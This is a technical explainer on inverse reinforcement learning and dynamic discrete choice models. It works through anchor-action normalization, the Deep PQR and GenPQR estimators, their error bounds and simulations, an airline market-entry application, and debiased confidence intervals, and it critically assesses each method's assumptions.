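The example needed almost no algebra because replacing leads to the same next state from every state. V(Good) therefore cancels out of every reward, leaving only the difference between the two soft values. An action that ends the process gives a similar shortcut (see the previous section). Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026) note in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL and Dynamic Discrete Choice Model* that economists call this kind of structure finite dependence.

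Hotz and Miller use the example of a couple who decide each period whether to be sterilized. Until then, a child arrives with a fixed probability each period, and the couple's payoff depends on how many children they have. Sterilization is irreversible, so its value is the payoff from the existing children over the rest of the couple's life. To value waiting one more period, the analyst considers next period with and without a birth. In each case, the analyst starts with the value of being sterilized then and uses next period's choice probabilities to add a correction for the chance that the couple would prefer to keep waiting.

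Hotz and Miller applied the method to white married couples in the National Fertility Survey of 1975, who could also choose temporary contraception. The payoff depended on the children's ages as well as their number, which made the state space too large to re-solve the problem at every trial value. Sterilization was not an anchor in the strict sense, because a sterilized couple still enjoys its children and pays for them, and the researchers had to estimate both amounts. They did set to zero the part of its payoff specific to the contraceptive method, which is a function of the mother's age and education. This is harmless because neither variable depends on which contraceptive method the couple uses.

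Other anchors require the full set of linear equations. With a few thousand states, a computer can solve them directly. It can also start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, which multiplies the largest error by at most β each time. A third option is to simulate the process from s, taking the anchor in every period and adding up the discounted values of g − log π(a₀|·). Kang warns that the simulated actions must be the anchor, because drawing them from the agent's own policy would solve a different equation. *A Simulation Estimator for Dynamic Models of Discrete Choice*, by Hotz, Miller and colleagues, combined the inversion with simulation to estimate models in which no action ends the process.

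### What the calculation needs

Geng and colleagues prove that their version of the calculation returns the true reward when the analyst has the exact policy, the exact transitions and a correct anchor. The machine example shows what happens when one of these inputs is wrong or missing.

- Exact choice probabilities. If the analyst puts the probability of replacing a Good machine at 0.19 instead of 0.20, V(Good) rises by 0.51, because the error recurs in every future period. The rewards for keeping rise only from 1.799 to 1.885 and from 0.825 to 0.871, since most of the error in V cancels between the present state and the next.
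- Known transition probabilities. V depends only on the transitions under the anchor, and those of another action matter only for that action's own reward. An analyst who thought that a Good machine wore out with probability 0.4 instead of 0.5 would put r(Good, Keep) at 1.716 and get everything else right. The agent must also believe the probabilities that the analyst uses, an assumption that Magnac and Thesmar state explicitly.
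- A known discount factor, which the choices do not reveal, as the previous section showed. Here r(Good, Keep) = 1.386 + 0.458β and r(Worn, Keep) = 0.916β.
- An anchor that the agent takes with positive probability in every state. Where the probability is zero, −log π(a₀|s) is infinite and the equation has no solution. Kang and colleagues claim recovery only for states that the agent's own behaviour can reach. Positive probability makes this restriction workable, because any state that the anchor leads to is then one that the agent can reach too.

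In a two-state example, the choice and transition probabilities can be estimated by counting. Counting fails when the state consists of many continuous variables, because hardly any state occurs twice. Smoothing across similar states helps, but only to a limited extent. According to Kang, the error of a standard smoothed estimate of the transition probabilities shrinks like N^(−c/d), where N is the number of observations, d is the number of state variables and c depends on how smooth the true probabilities are. With ten variables instead of one, and the same c, matching the accuracy of 1,000 observations would take 1,000^10 observations. Geng and colleagues used neural networks for problems of this kind.

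## Deep PQR: estimating policy, Q-function and reward in turn

When an airline decides whether to fly a route, the state consists of populations, distances, rivals and the airline's own network, which is too many variables for counting to work. Geng and colleagues brought the anchor action into deep IRL to handle such problems. Their method, Deep PQR, replaces the tables of the machine example with neural networks, which are flexible functions fitted to data. The letters stand for policy, Q-function and reward, which the method estimates in that order.

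The analyst supplies a record of states, actions and next states, along with an anchor action a₀ whose payoff g(s) is known, the discount factor β and the shock scale α. With these inputs, the reward may depend on the action and the transitions may be random, whereas AIRL's guarantee requires deterministic transitions and a reward that depends only on the state.

### From the record to a reward

The policy comes from AIRL's adversarial training, without the part of AIRL that tries to separate reward from shaping. The classifier's score is a free function f(s,a), and the classifier puts the probability that an action came from the demonstrator at

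exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π̂(a|s)),

where π̂ is the learning policy. Once π̂ matches the demonstrator, f equals log π, as in the first section. The later steps use only π̂, so any other estimator of choice probabilities would serve as well.

The next step estimates the Q-value of the anchor. The previous section solved for the soft value V(s), which equals Q(s,a₀) − α log π(a₀|s). Rewriting the anchor value equation in terms of Q(s,a₀) gives

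Q(s,a₀) = g(s) + β E[Q(s',a₀) − α log π(a₀|s') | s,a₀].

The expectation is over next states that follow the anchor, and the records in which the agent took the anchor are a sample of exactly those. Deep PQR therefore sets the other records aside and runs fitted Q-iteration, a standard method that alternates between computing targets and fitting a network to them. A network h(s) starts near zero. For every anchor record the algorithm computes the target g(s) + β[h(s') − α log π̂(a₀|s')], then retrains h to predict these targets from s, and it repeats this for N rounds. A network that minimizes squared error predicts the average target, so it averages over next states without an estimate of the transition probabilities. Log ratios then supply the other actions:

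Q̂(s,a) = h(s) + α log π̂(a|s) − α log π̂(a₀|s).

For the reward, another network m(s,a) learns to predict h(s') − α log π̂(a₀|s') from s and a, this time on all the records. It estimates the expected soft value of the next state, so the estimated reward is r̂(s,a) = Q̂(s,a) − β m(s,a).

The Good-or-Worn machine from the previous section, again with β = 0.9 and replacing as a zero anchor, shows how the iteration converges. Replacing leads to Good from either state, so h is the same in both. With exact choice probabilities and exact averages, h is 1.448 after one round, 2.752 after two and 9.434 after ten, and it converges to 14.485. After ten rounds Q̂ is still 5.05 too low. The discounted value of the next state is too low by nine tenths of that, which leaves the estimated rewards 0.505 too low. Keeping a Good machine is estimated at 1.294 instead of 1.799, and replacing at −0.505 instead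 of zero. After fifty rounds the error in the rewards is below 0.01. An analyst can use the anchor as a check, because the last step estimates its payoff along with all the others. An estimate far from g(s) points to a fault in the iteration or the networks, but an estimate close to g(s) is no evidence that g was right.

The analyst's assumption enters only through g in the fitted Q-iteration. Geng and colleagues prove that any error φ(s) this assumption leaves in the Q-function changes the final reward by a shaping term with potential φ. The choice of anchor also determines how much data the iteration has. In a long record of the machine, one entry in three is a replacement, the anchor action, so the network h is trained on only that third.

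### The theorems

Theorem 1 is the exact-recovery result from the previous section. The method returns the true Q-function and reward if the transition probabilities are known, the policy is exact and the anchor is correct. The theorem does not involve networks or samples.

Theorem 2 bounds the error when the analyst has only data. With probability at least 1 − P, the absolute error of the reward, averaged over the states and actions in the training data, is at most the sum of five terms:

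- (1+β)C/(1−β) · e_Q
- e_r
- 2(1+β)C/(1−β) · βᴺ
- 2αε/(1−β)
- a term of order √(log(n(N+2)C/P)/n)

C is a constant that depends on the problem, and n is the number of training examples. The βᴺ term here includes the factor 2/(1−β) from the proof, which the printed theorem omits.

The quantity e_Q is the largest prediction error that the network h makes on new data in any round. Each round builds its targets from the previous round's network, so errors accumulate, and with β = 0.9, e_Q is multiplied by 19C. The corresponding error for the network m, e_r, enters only once because m's targets don't depend on an earlier version of m. Both errors have the form √(2 yᵀH⁻¹y / n), where y lists the targets and the matrix H measures how similar the inputs are. Roughly, the error is smaller when similar inputs have similar targets.

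The βᴺ term is the error from stopping after N rounds, as in the machine example. With β = 0.9, it takes 44 rounds to bring βᴺ below one per cent. The last term is sampling error, which shrinks as n grows.

The policy-error term uses ε, the largest error in log π̂ over all states and actions. Its factor can be built up from the steps of the algorithm:

- Getting Q̂(s,a) from the anchor's Q-value takes two log probabilities, which can add 2αε.
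- Every round of the iteration uses a log probability at the next state. This adds βαε per round and accumulates to βαε/(1−β). The reward inherits that error from the current Q-value and again, discounted, from the next state's value, so it counts 1+β times.
- The next state's value contains one more log probability, worth βαε.

The sum is αε[2 + β(1+β)/(1−β) + β], which simplifies to 2αε/(1−β). With α = 1 this is 20ε for β = 0.9 and 200ε for β = 0.99.

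The factor describes a worst case. Estimating the probability of replacing a Good machine at 0.19 instead of 0.20 makes ε about 0.051, so the bound allows an error of 1.03 in the reward. The actual errors in the previous section were only 0.086 and 0.046. It is harder to keep ε small everywhere, including at actions the agent almost never takes. If the true probability is 0.001 and the estimate is 0.01, ε is 2.3 and the bound is 46, too large to be useful. Geng and colleagues suggest capping small probabilities because their logarithms are otherwise very large in magnitude, but a cap at 0.01 would replace 0.001 with 0.01 and produce this same error.

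The Deep PQR paper also compares its bound with one for ordinary fitted Q-iteration, which has to find the agent's best action in every round. That bound multiplies the network error by 2βC/(1−β)², or 180C when β = 0.9. Deep PQR's bound for the Q-function multiplies it by C/(1−β), or 10C, because the iteration involves only one action.

The assumptions behind Theorem 2 are far from ordinary practice. The networks have a single hidden layer, start from random weights and train by gradient descent. The hidden layer must be very wide, and its width must grow as a power of n. The training examples are assumed to be independent draws, although in a real record each state depends on the one before. Rewards must be bounded. Repeatedly taking the anchor action from any recorded state must not lead too often to states that are rare in the record. The theorem also uses the same n for both regressions,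 although one of them has only the anchor records. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that deep methods of this kind did not yet have theoretical guarantees and that a key constant is very hard to work out in practice. An analyst can use the bound to see which errors compound, but not to work out how wrong a particular estimate is.

### Simulated agents

A simulation lets researchers compare an estimated reward with the true one. Geng and colleagues built environments with 5, 10, 20 and 40 state variables and five actions, numbered 0 to 4. The reward is the action's number times a hyperbolic tangent function of the state and action, so action 0 always gives zero reward and serves as the anchor. They trained an agent with β = 0.9 and α = 1, recorded 50,000 of its steps, and gave the methods the values of β and α.

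The results appear only as charts. Deep PQR had the lowest mean squared error for the reward at every number of state variables tested, and errors grew as that number increased. A version of maximum-entropy IRL that treats the Q-function as the reward had the highest error. Deep PQR estimates the Q-function by adding the outputs of three networks, so its estimates were poor early in training. After enough training, they were much more accurate than those of maximum-entropy IRL.

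The rivals received help, and the kind of help affects what the comparison is worth:

- In the Q-function test, maximum-entropy IRL received the true Q-value of one state and action, which improved its results considerably.
- SPL-GD, a method that assumes a linear reward, was designed for a finite list of states. To use it here, Geng and colleagues gave it the true Q-function and soft values and fitted a linear regression to the rewards these imply. Its error therefore measures how badly a linear function fits a curved reward, and says nothing about how well SPL-GD copes with planning.
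- In the reward test, the researchers re-based every rival's estimate by subtracting its own figure for the anchor, so that the anchor paid zero under all the methods.

Re-basing is the static normalization, which distorts rewards in a dynamic model like this one. The distortion is worst for AIRL's state-only reward, which is the same for every action, so subtracting the anchor action's reward leaves zero everywhere. If the researchers applied the procedure as they describe it, they compared Deep PQR with this all-zero reward.

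The test environment was also easier than the settings Deep PQR is meant to handle. Each action moves every state variable by a fixed amount, unless the move would take the agent outside the permitted region, in which case the agent lands at a random point. The transitions are therefore deterministic almost everywhere, so the tests provide little evidence about how Deep PQR handles random transitions. AIRL's failure here must come mainly from its assumption that the reward does not depend on the action.

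*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) reports results averaged over 100 repetitions. It uses an adapted version of the same environment, with five state variables, five actions and 1,000 trajectories of ten steps.

| Reward estimate | Mean squared error | Correlation with the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Deep PQR | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 1.17 | 0.35 |
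| AIRL, state-only reward | 2.17 | −0.01 |
| log π̂(a\|s) | 3.40 | 0.37 |

Deep PQR again has a smaller error than maximum-entropy IRL and AIRL, though the order of those two is reversed. The log π reward from the first section (bottom row) has the largest error, even though it reproduces the estimated policy perfectly.

### Where the method did worse

Geng and colleagues also tested a case that violates their assumption. They made the reward depend only on the state, with ten state variables, and used a randomly chosen action as Deep PQR's zero anchor. AIRL recovered the reward best in this test.

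The algebra of the previous section shows what Deep PQR must have estimated. Let W(s) be the discounted total of true rewards for an agent that starts in s and takes the supposed anchor forever. Setting the anchor's payoff to zero is shaping with Φ = −W, and the reward of any other action becomes

β (E[W(s') | s,a] − E[W(s') | s,a₀]).

In a given state, all actions have the same true reward. Their estimated rewards differ because each estimate includes the advantage of the state the action leads to over the state the anchor action leads to. More data would make the estimates more precise but would not correct this error.

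The discount factor tests used ten state variables and agents with true discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 0.9, while Deep PQR always assumed 0.9. For the myopic agent, whose discount factor is 0, maximum-entropy IRL was very accurate and beat Deep PQR. This was expected, because a myopic agent's Q-function is its reward. As the true value approached 0.9, Deep PQR improved and the error of maximum-entropy IRL became very large. Deep PQR's error was moderate at all three values. In the machine example, assuming 0.9 for a myopic owner would overstate the reward for keeping a Good machine by 0.41 and a Worn one by 0.82.

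Assuming the wrong shock scale caused larger errors. The true values tested were 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and with an assumed value of 1, the error was far larger at 0.1 than at 1. Much of this error comes from rescaling the reward. Geng and colleagues prove that when the anchor action's reward is zero, the estimated reward is proportional to the assumed scale α, so an analyst who uses 1 when the truth is 0.1 gets rewards ten times too large. This greatly increases the squared error but does not change the ranking of actions and states. For analysts who know the average reward in the data from another source, they propose running Deep PQR with α = 1, then setting α to the known average divided by the estimated one.

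The Deep PQR formula for an anchor action with a nonzero payoff g(s) needs a correction. It uses g(s)/(1−β), but it should use the expected discounted sum of g over the states the agent visits while repeatedly taking the anchor action. The two are equal only if g stays constant along that path.

### The airline study

Geng and colleagues applied Deep PQR to real data on airlines' decisions to enter markets. The markets were the 1,770 pairs formed by the 60 US metropolitan areas with the most itineraries in 2002. Each of 11 carriers chooses whether to enter each market, and not entering is the anchor action, with a payoff of zero. The state includes the distance between the cities, their populations, passenger density, the number of non-stop competitors, whether the carrier already flies the route, and how large its operations are at each end. They assumed β = 0.95 and α = 1, trained on data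 from 2013 and 2014, and tested predictions on data from January 2015.

Deep PQR predicted the carriers' decisions better than SPL-GD, with a lower negative log-likelihood (the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the carrier's actual decision). The researchers also found the estimates plausible, since American Airlines' five most rewarding markets all involve Dallas, its biggest hub.

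The data as described have problems. The 11 carriers include TWA, America West, Northwest and Continental, which had all disappeared through mergers before 2013, and Geng and colleagues do not explain where these carriers' decisions in 2013 and 2014 come from. The chart of American's best markets includes "Dallas to Australia", presumably a misreading of AUS, the airport code for Austin. The charts for Alaska Airlines and Southwest list the same five markets in the same order. These may be slips in presentation, but the argument that the rewards look sensible depends on those charts.

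Dallas also gives a reason to doubt the anchor. Geng and colleagues attribute the high rewards there to the hub, which lowers the cost of entering connecting markets. If routes affect one another in this way, a carrier that stays out of one market can lose connecting passengers on its other routes, so the payoff of staying out is neither zero nor the same for every carrier.

The researchers then varied the number of non-stop competitors in every market from five to nine and computed each carrier's average probability of entering. Most carriers became less likely to enter as competition increased, especially the smaller ones, but American Airlines became more likely to enter. Geng and colleagues attribute this to unobserved confounders, meaning factors missing from the state that affect both American's decisions and those of its rivals. For example, strong business demand would attract both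 American and its competitors to a market, and the estimated reward would then incorrectly include the competitors' presence as a benefit. They suggest using instrumental variables, which would require a variable that changes the number of competitors without otherwise affecting the payoff of entry.

No choice of anchor can fix this, because the problem is in the list of state variables. The same factor may also distort the other ten carriers' estimates without being strong enough to reverse their direction. If the exercise changed only the current number of competitors and not the transition probabilities, it did not need a reward, because the policy network already gives the probability of entry in a state with nine competitors.

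The airline data cannot show that Deep PQR recovered the true rewards, because nobody observes the payoff of entering a market directly. The likelihood cannot show this either, because rewards estimated with a different g would give exactly the same likelihood on the January 2015 data. Deep PQR's lower negative log-likelihood shows that its networks describe the carriers' choices better than a linear reward does. Testing the rewards would require outside evidence, such as profits by route or the carriers' reactions to a change in how markets evolve.

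### How later work judges Deep PQR

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* keeps the basic design and treats Deep PQR as a special case of a more general method, GenPQR, covered in the next section. It credits Deep PQR with taking only the policy from AIRL, so mistakes in AIRL's reward model do no harm. It criticizes Deep PQR for needing one fixed anchor action that the agent takes often, for fitting an unnecessary reward network, and for having a guarantee that depends on the worst policy error and on one type of network.

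In its simulations, Deep PQR's mean squared error fell from 2.60 with 311 anchor records to 1.48 with 1,559 and 0.70 with 6,280. When the researchers held the sample at 2,500 trajectories and raised the number of actions from 5 to 40, the number of anchor records fell from about 6,400 to 800 and the error rose above 4. The error of GenPQR, which learns from the records of all actions, stayed below 0.5.

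Part of that gap may come from stopping the fitted iteration too early. The simulation details give eight rounds. If Deep PQR also ran for eight rounds from a start near zero, 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent, of the starting error would remain, and its estimates would be too low, as in the machine example. For an agent that picks among 40 actions almost evenly, every reward would be about 1.4 too low, adding 2.0 to the squared error. GenPQR removes this kind of error by subtracting the anchor's value at the end. In a test with 20 actions, the researchers tried resetting the anchor's estimated reward to zero, which reduced Deep PQR's error by only 3.5 per cent. But if they reset only the anchor's reward, the other 19 actions would have kept their errors.

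Kang and colleagues credit Deep PQR with estimating values without assuming a formula for the reward, and with having far fewer Bellman equations to solve. They warn that fitted iteration methods, which include Deep PQR, can diverge even with unlimited data and perfect optimization. They left Deep PQR out of their table comparing methods, so the warning is not based on a test of Deep PQR itself.

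Errors can grow from round to round even when there is only one action to evaluate. John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published an example of this type in 1996. Suppose the anchor action leads from state A to state B and from B back to B, and gives zero reward. The agent nearly always chooses it, so its true Q-value is practically zero in both states. The analyst's function has a single adjustable number w and assigns w to A and 2w to B, so it can represent the true values with w = 0. Both states lead to B, so both targets are 2βw. If A and B are equally common in the record, the least-squares fit to these targets gives a new w equal to 1.2β times the old one. With β = 0.9, any initial error grows by 8 per cent every round. Theorem 2 rules this out by assuming networks wide enough to fit whatever targets they receive, but an analyst with a modest network and few anchor records cannot rely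 on that assumption.

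## Recovering rewards with classification and regression

Deep PQR requires an action with a known reward, and it estimates values only from the records in which the agent took that action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, by Lars van der Laan, Nathan Kallus and Aurélien Bibaut, relaxes both restrictions. The analyst fixes an average of the rewards in each state, which need not be the reward of any single action, and recovers the rewards with a classifier and repeated regressions on all the records.

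### Fixing an average payoff in each state

Let ν(a|s) be a reference policy, a set of weights on the actions that sum to one in each state. The analyst chooses these weights, and nobody has to behave that way. The normalization is

Σ_a ν(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s),

where g is a known function of the state. Like an anchor, it supplies one number per state, as many as the choices leave undetermined.

To see that this is enough, start from the identity behind the anchor value equation, which holds for every action:

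V(s) = r(s,a) − log π(a|s) + β E[V(s') | s,a].

Multiply it by ν(a|s) and add up over the actions. The unknown rewards combine into g(s):

V(s) = Σ_a ν(a|s) { g(s) − log π(a|s) + β E[V(s') | s,a] }.

This is the equation for the value of following ν forever and collecting g(s) − log π(a|s) each period. Only V is unknown, and by the argument used for the anchor, the equation has exactly one solution. Substituting V into the identity then gives the reward of every action.

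Several familiar rules are choices of ν and g:

- An anchor action. ν puts all its weight on a₀, so the condition becomes r(s,a₀) = g(s).
- A sum-to-zero rule. With k actions, ν gives each a weight of 1/k and g is zero, so the payoffs in each state add up to zero.
- An average fixed by observed outcomes. ν is the agent's own policy π, and g(s) is the average outcome in state s. The analyst takes g from a second dataset, such as patients' conditions and how they fared, collected where people choose as the agent does. This dataset doesn't have to record the actions.
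- A known long-run value. If records of standard medical care show the total discounted reward h(s) that it earns from each state, ν is standard care and g(s) is h(s) minus the discounted h expected next period under that care.

The Good-or-Worn machine shows how outcomes can replace an anchor. With the payoff from replacement set to zero, the payoff from keeping was 1.799 for a Good machine and 0.825 for a Worn one. The owner keeps Good machines 80 per cent of the time and Worn ones 50 per cent, so the average payoffs in the two states are 1.439 and 0.412. An analyst who knew only these two averages and the choice and transition probabilities would recover all four payoffs without assuming that the payoff from replacement is zero.

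The averages must be in units of the shock scale and exclude the private shocks. People tend to take an action when its shock is favourable, so including the shocks would make the average too high by the entropy of the policy, which is 0.50 for a Good machine and 0.69 for a Worn one.

### The sum-to-zero rule and the machine

Giving Keep and Replace a weight of one half each, with g at zero, turns the equations for V into

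V(Good) = 0.916 + 0.9 [0.75 V(Good) + 0.25 V(Worn)]

V(Worn) = 0.693 + 0.9 [0.5 V(Good) + 0.5 V(Worn)].

The constants are the averages of −log π over the two actions. The solution is V(Good) = 8.515 and V(Worn) = 8.227, which gives the rewards in the right-hand column.

| | Replace pays zero | Payoffs sum to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Keep, Good | 1.799 | 0.758 |
| Replace, Good | 0 | −0.758 |
| Keep, Worn | 0.825 | 0.130 |
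| Replace, Worn | 0 | −0.130 |
| Advantage of keeping, Good | 1.799 | 1.516 |
| Advantage of keeping, Worn | 0.825 | 0.259 |
| V(Good) − V(Worn) | 0.916 | 0.288 |

The payoffs in both columns produce the same choices, but the gap between the two actions' payoffs falls from 1.799 to 1.516 for a Good machine and by more than two thirds for a Worn machine. Even the difference between two payoffs in the same state therefore depends on the normalization.

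The change comes from the averages in the bottom row. With replacement at zero, the two payoffs average 0.90 for a Good machine and 0.41 for a Worn one. The sum-to-zero rule sets both averages to zero, which removes much of the Good machine's advantage. An owner who keeps a Good machine then has less to lose if it wears out, so a smaller immediate payoff is enough to explain why he keeps it. The gap between the payoffs from keeping and replacing a Good machine is 1.386, the log odds of keeping, plus 0.45 times the difference in value between a Good machine and a Worn one.

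The sum-to-zero rule is as strong an assumption as an anchor, although it looks neutral because it treats all actions alike. It is also harder to check against the setting, and it depends on how the analyst lists the actions. For example, splitting replacement into two actions by brand would raise the total weight on replacing from a half to two thirds.

### From a classifier to a reward

The algorithm, GenPQR, begins with any classifier that predicts the action from the state and reports probabilities π̂(a|s). It then solves

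q(s,a) = log π̂(a|s) − g(s) + β E[Σ_b ν(b|s') q(s',b) | s,a].

Here q is the value of taking action a now and following ν afterwards, when the reward is log π̂ − g. Estimating q is a standard problem in reinforcement learning. One method, fitted Q-evaluation, starts from q = 0 and alternates between computing targets and fitting a regression to them. Deep PQR does the same, but fitted Q-evaluation uses the records of all actions.

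The reward then takes only a subtraction:

r̂(s,a) = q̂(s,a) − Σ_b ν(b|s) q̂(s,b) + g(s).

This works because the ν-average of q in state s is −V(s), so the formula is the identity for the reward in another form.

With exact probabilities and replacement as the zero anchor, the estimated rewards for keeping the machine are 1.386 and 0 after one round. After two rounds they equal the true values, 1.799 and 0.825, whereas Deep PQR's estimates were still 0.505 too low after ten. After the second round, q is still about 13 away from its final values, but the error is the same for both actions in a state, so the subtraction removes it. Convergence is this fast only because replacing the machine leads to the same state from every state.

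GenPQR therefore does not need the network that Deep PQR trains to predict the next state's value. Its estimates also satisfy the normalization exactly, so the analyst loses a small diagnostic available in Deep PQR, where the estimated anchor payoff can reveal a faulty fit. To change the normalization, the analyst can keep the classifier and repeat only the regressions.

Learning from the records of all actions helps only if the regression shares information across actions. If it used a separate table entry for every state and action, the entries for the anchor action would still depend only on that action's records. The neural network in the simulations shares information by adding an adjustment for each action to a component common to all actions.

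Splitting IRL into classification and regression is an older idea. *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* notes that a classifier picks the action with the highest score, much as an optimal agent picks the action with the highest Q-value. One of the two algorithms it proposes treats the score as a Q-function and inverts the Bellman equation to recover a reward. Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013), in *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*, tested that algorithm on a highway driving simulator and on the mountain car problem, a standard control exercise. Adding any function of the state to the scores leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged but shapes the reward. Whatever determined the level of the scores during training therefore also determined the normalization, which was left unstated.

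### How errors reach the reward

The error bound in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* uses root-mean-square errors over the recorded states and actions, written ‖·‖:

‖r̂ − r‖ ≤ √C₁ { ‖q̂ − q‖ + [1 + β√C₂/(1−β)] ‖log π̂ − log π‖ }.

Here q is the exact solution for the estimated policy π̂, so the first error comes from the regressions and the second from the classifier. C₁ is the largest value of ν(a|s)/π(a|s). C₂ is C₁ times two measures of how much the states that ν would visit differ from the recorded states.

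In a long record of the machine, setting ν equal to the owner's policy makes C₁ and C₂ equal to 1, and the bound multiplies the classifier's error by 10. Under the sum-to-zero rule, C₁ is 2.5, C₂ is 4 and the multiplier is 30. A reference policy close to the agent's behavior is therefore statistically safer, if its average payoff is known. The bound assumes that g is exact.

The theorem does not apply when replacement is the anchor. It requires the long-run states under ν to cover the recorded next states, but an owner who always replaces ends up with only Good machines, while the record contains many Worn ones. Taken literally, this requirement excludes every anchor that restarts or ends the process, although such anchors make the calculation easiest. The same argument works with a weaker coefficient, which the researchers define for their analysis of fitted Q-evaluation. For the machine,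 this coefficient equals 9 and gives a multiplier of about 63.

If the classifier estimates the probability of replacing a Good machine as 0.19 instead of 0.20, its root-mean-square log error is 0.019. The repaired bound on the reward error is then 1.19, while the actual error is 0.06. Deep PQR's bound for the same mistake was 1.03, so the new analysis, though more general, is not always tighter.

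When the analyst uses fitted Q-evaluation, the bound also includes the sampling error of each regression, the error from targets that the regression cannot represent, and an error from stopping after K rounds, which shrinks like βᴷ. The bound holds for any regression method with suitable guarantees, whereas Deep PQR's theorem covers one type of network. The classifier's part of the bound now has a factor of 1/√p, where p is the smallest choice probability. This factor is about 32 when p is 0.001, so rewards are still hard to recover when agents almost never take some action.

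### Simulated comparisons

The simulations use the adapted Deep PQR environment described in the previous section, and both methods received the same AIRL policy estimate.

| Trajectories | Anchor records | Squared error, Deep PQR | Squared error, GenPQR | Correlation, Deep PQR | Correlation, GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 311 | 2.60 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 1,559 | 1.48 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
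| 2,500 | 6,280 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

GenPQR's advantage is large when anchor records are scarce. In the bottom row, where the anchor was also made more common, the two methods' estimates correlate equally well with the true reward.

GenPQR works with any classifier and regression method, but its accuracy depends on which ones are used. In a test with 1,000 trajectories, its squared error was 0.63 when AIRL supplied the probabilities and neural networks did the regressions. Using an ordinary neural classifier instead of AIRL reduced the error to 0.37, and the classifier predicted held-out choices better and took less than a fifth of the time. When boosted decision trees did the regressions, the error was 1.07 whichever classifier supplied the probabilities, worse than Deep PQR's 0.79. The trees ran for only four rounds and the networks for eight, which may account for some of the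 difference.

Another experiment used outcome data to fix the average payoff. The agent had 20 actions, and the main record held 2,500 trajectories without rewards. A separate sample contained states and noisy outcomes but no actions. With 100 trajectories of outcomes, the squared error was 0.452, about the same as the 0.443 that GenPQR achieved with a correct zero anchor and no outcome data. The error fell to 0.319 with 250 trajectories and 0.210 with 5,000. Supplying the true policy and averages reduced it to 0.097, so estimating those two inputs caused about half of the error with 5,000 trajectories. The design doesn't show how much of the gain over the anchor came from the additional data and how much from using the agent's own policy as the reference, a choice the error bound also favours.

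### Why machine-learning estimates spoil confidence intervals

An analyst often wants a single number, such as the average payoff of an action or the long-run value of a policy, along with a margin of error. Plugging the estimated policy and Q-function into the formula for that number can give a misleading confidence interval. Machine-learning methods accept some bias in exchange for less noise, by smoothing over nearby states or shrinking estimates towards zero. The resulting errors have the same sign across many states, so they don't average out. They usually shrink more slowly than 1/√n, the rate at which a standard confidence interval narrows with n observations, so a large sample can produce a narrow interval that excludes the true value.

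To obtain valid intervals, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, add a correction that they compute from the same kind of records. Take the long-run value of some policy η when the reward is log π. The plug-in estimate is the average of V̂ over the starting states, and the correction is the average over all records of

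w(s) { [η(a|s)/π̂(a|s)] [log π̂(a|s) + β V̂(s') − q̂(s,a)] + η(a|s)/π̂(a|s) − 1 }.

Here V̂ and q̂ are the estimated values of following η. The weight w(s) compares how often η would visit state s, discounting later visits, to how often s appears in the recorded data.

The error in the Bellman equation at one record is log π̂ + βV̂(s') − q̂. These errors average zero if q̂ is right, and a systematic deviation from zero measures how far off the value estimate is. The remaining part, η/π̂ − 1, is a check on the classifier, because the ratio η/π̂ averages one across the actions the agent took in a state if π̂ is right.

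Suppose η always replaces, the machine starts Good, and the classifier again estimates the replacement probability as 0.19 when it is really 0.20. The true value is log 0.20 / 0.1 = −16.094, but the plug-in estimate is −16.607, an error of 0.513. In a long record, the owner replaces Good machines 20 per cent of the time, so η/π̂ averages 0.20/0.19 = 1.0526. The excess over 1, summed over all discounted periods, gives a correction of 0.526, which reduces the error to 0.013.

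The remaining error is on the order of the classifier's squared error plus products of errors in the other estimates, such as the error in w times the error in q̂. If each of these errors shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), their squares and products shrink faster than 1/√n, and ordinary sampling noise dominates. The usual 95 per cent interval, plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is then valid in large samples. The analyst must also fit the classifier and value functions on different trajectories from those used for the correction, rotating the groups so that all the data are used.

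A normalized reward adds another Bellman equation, for following ν. Errors in this equation also enter the correction, with weights that the analyst has to estimate separately. Hao and colleagues find a related problem when a normalized reward is used in a new environment. If the analyst treats the estimated reward as known, its error passes directly into the new value estimates. Solving the equations of both environments together removes this effect to a first approximation.

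### What the intervals cover

Van der Laan and colleagues derive corrections for several quantities:

- the value of a fixed policy, under log π or under a normalized reward
- the value of an agent who chooses again after losing some actions
- the coefficients of the best linear approximation to a normalized reward, such as a replacement cost in Rust's model.

All of these are averages over states. The theory doesn't give an interval for the reward at one exact value of a continuous state.

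Their simulations test the coverage of 95 per cent intervals for two of these quantities, meaning the share of samples in which the interval contains the true value. The environment has two continuous state variables, four actions and random transitions. Each row below summarizes 300 simulated samples.

| Quantity | Transitions | Plug-in bias | Corrected bias | Standard deviation, corrected | Coverage |
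|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | 2,500 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 0.112 | 93.7% |
| Fixed policy | 5,000 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.080 | 91.3% |
| Fixed policy | 10,000 | 0.082 | 0.014 | 0.049 | 97.0% |
| Agent without one action | 2,500 | 0.115 | −0.028 | 0.067 | 90.0% |
| Agent without one action | 5,000 | 0.083 | −0.013 | 0.045 | 91.3% |
| Agent without one action | 10,000 | 0.064 | −0.009 | 0.029 | 94.3% |

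With 300 samples, coverage figures are uncertain by about 1.3 percentage points, so the shortfalls at 90.0 and 91.3 per cent are real. At 10,000 transitions, coverage is close to its target. The researchers report no intervals for the plug-in estimates, but their bias and spread imply that intervals of the usual width would cover the true value only about 60 per cent of the time for the fixed policy and 40 per cent for the restricted agent.

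The test is easier than most applications because the classifier had the correct functional form for the agent's policy and the value functions were quadratic polynomials, not neural networks. Neither simulated quantity involves a normalized reward, so the coverage of intervals that depend on an anchor remains untested.

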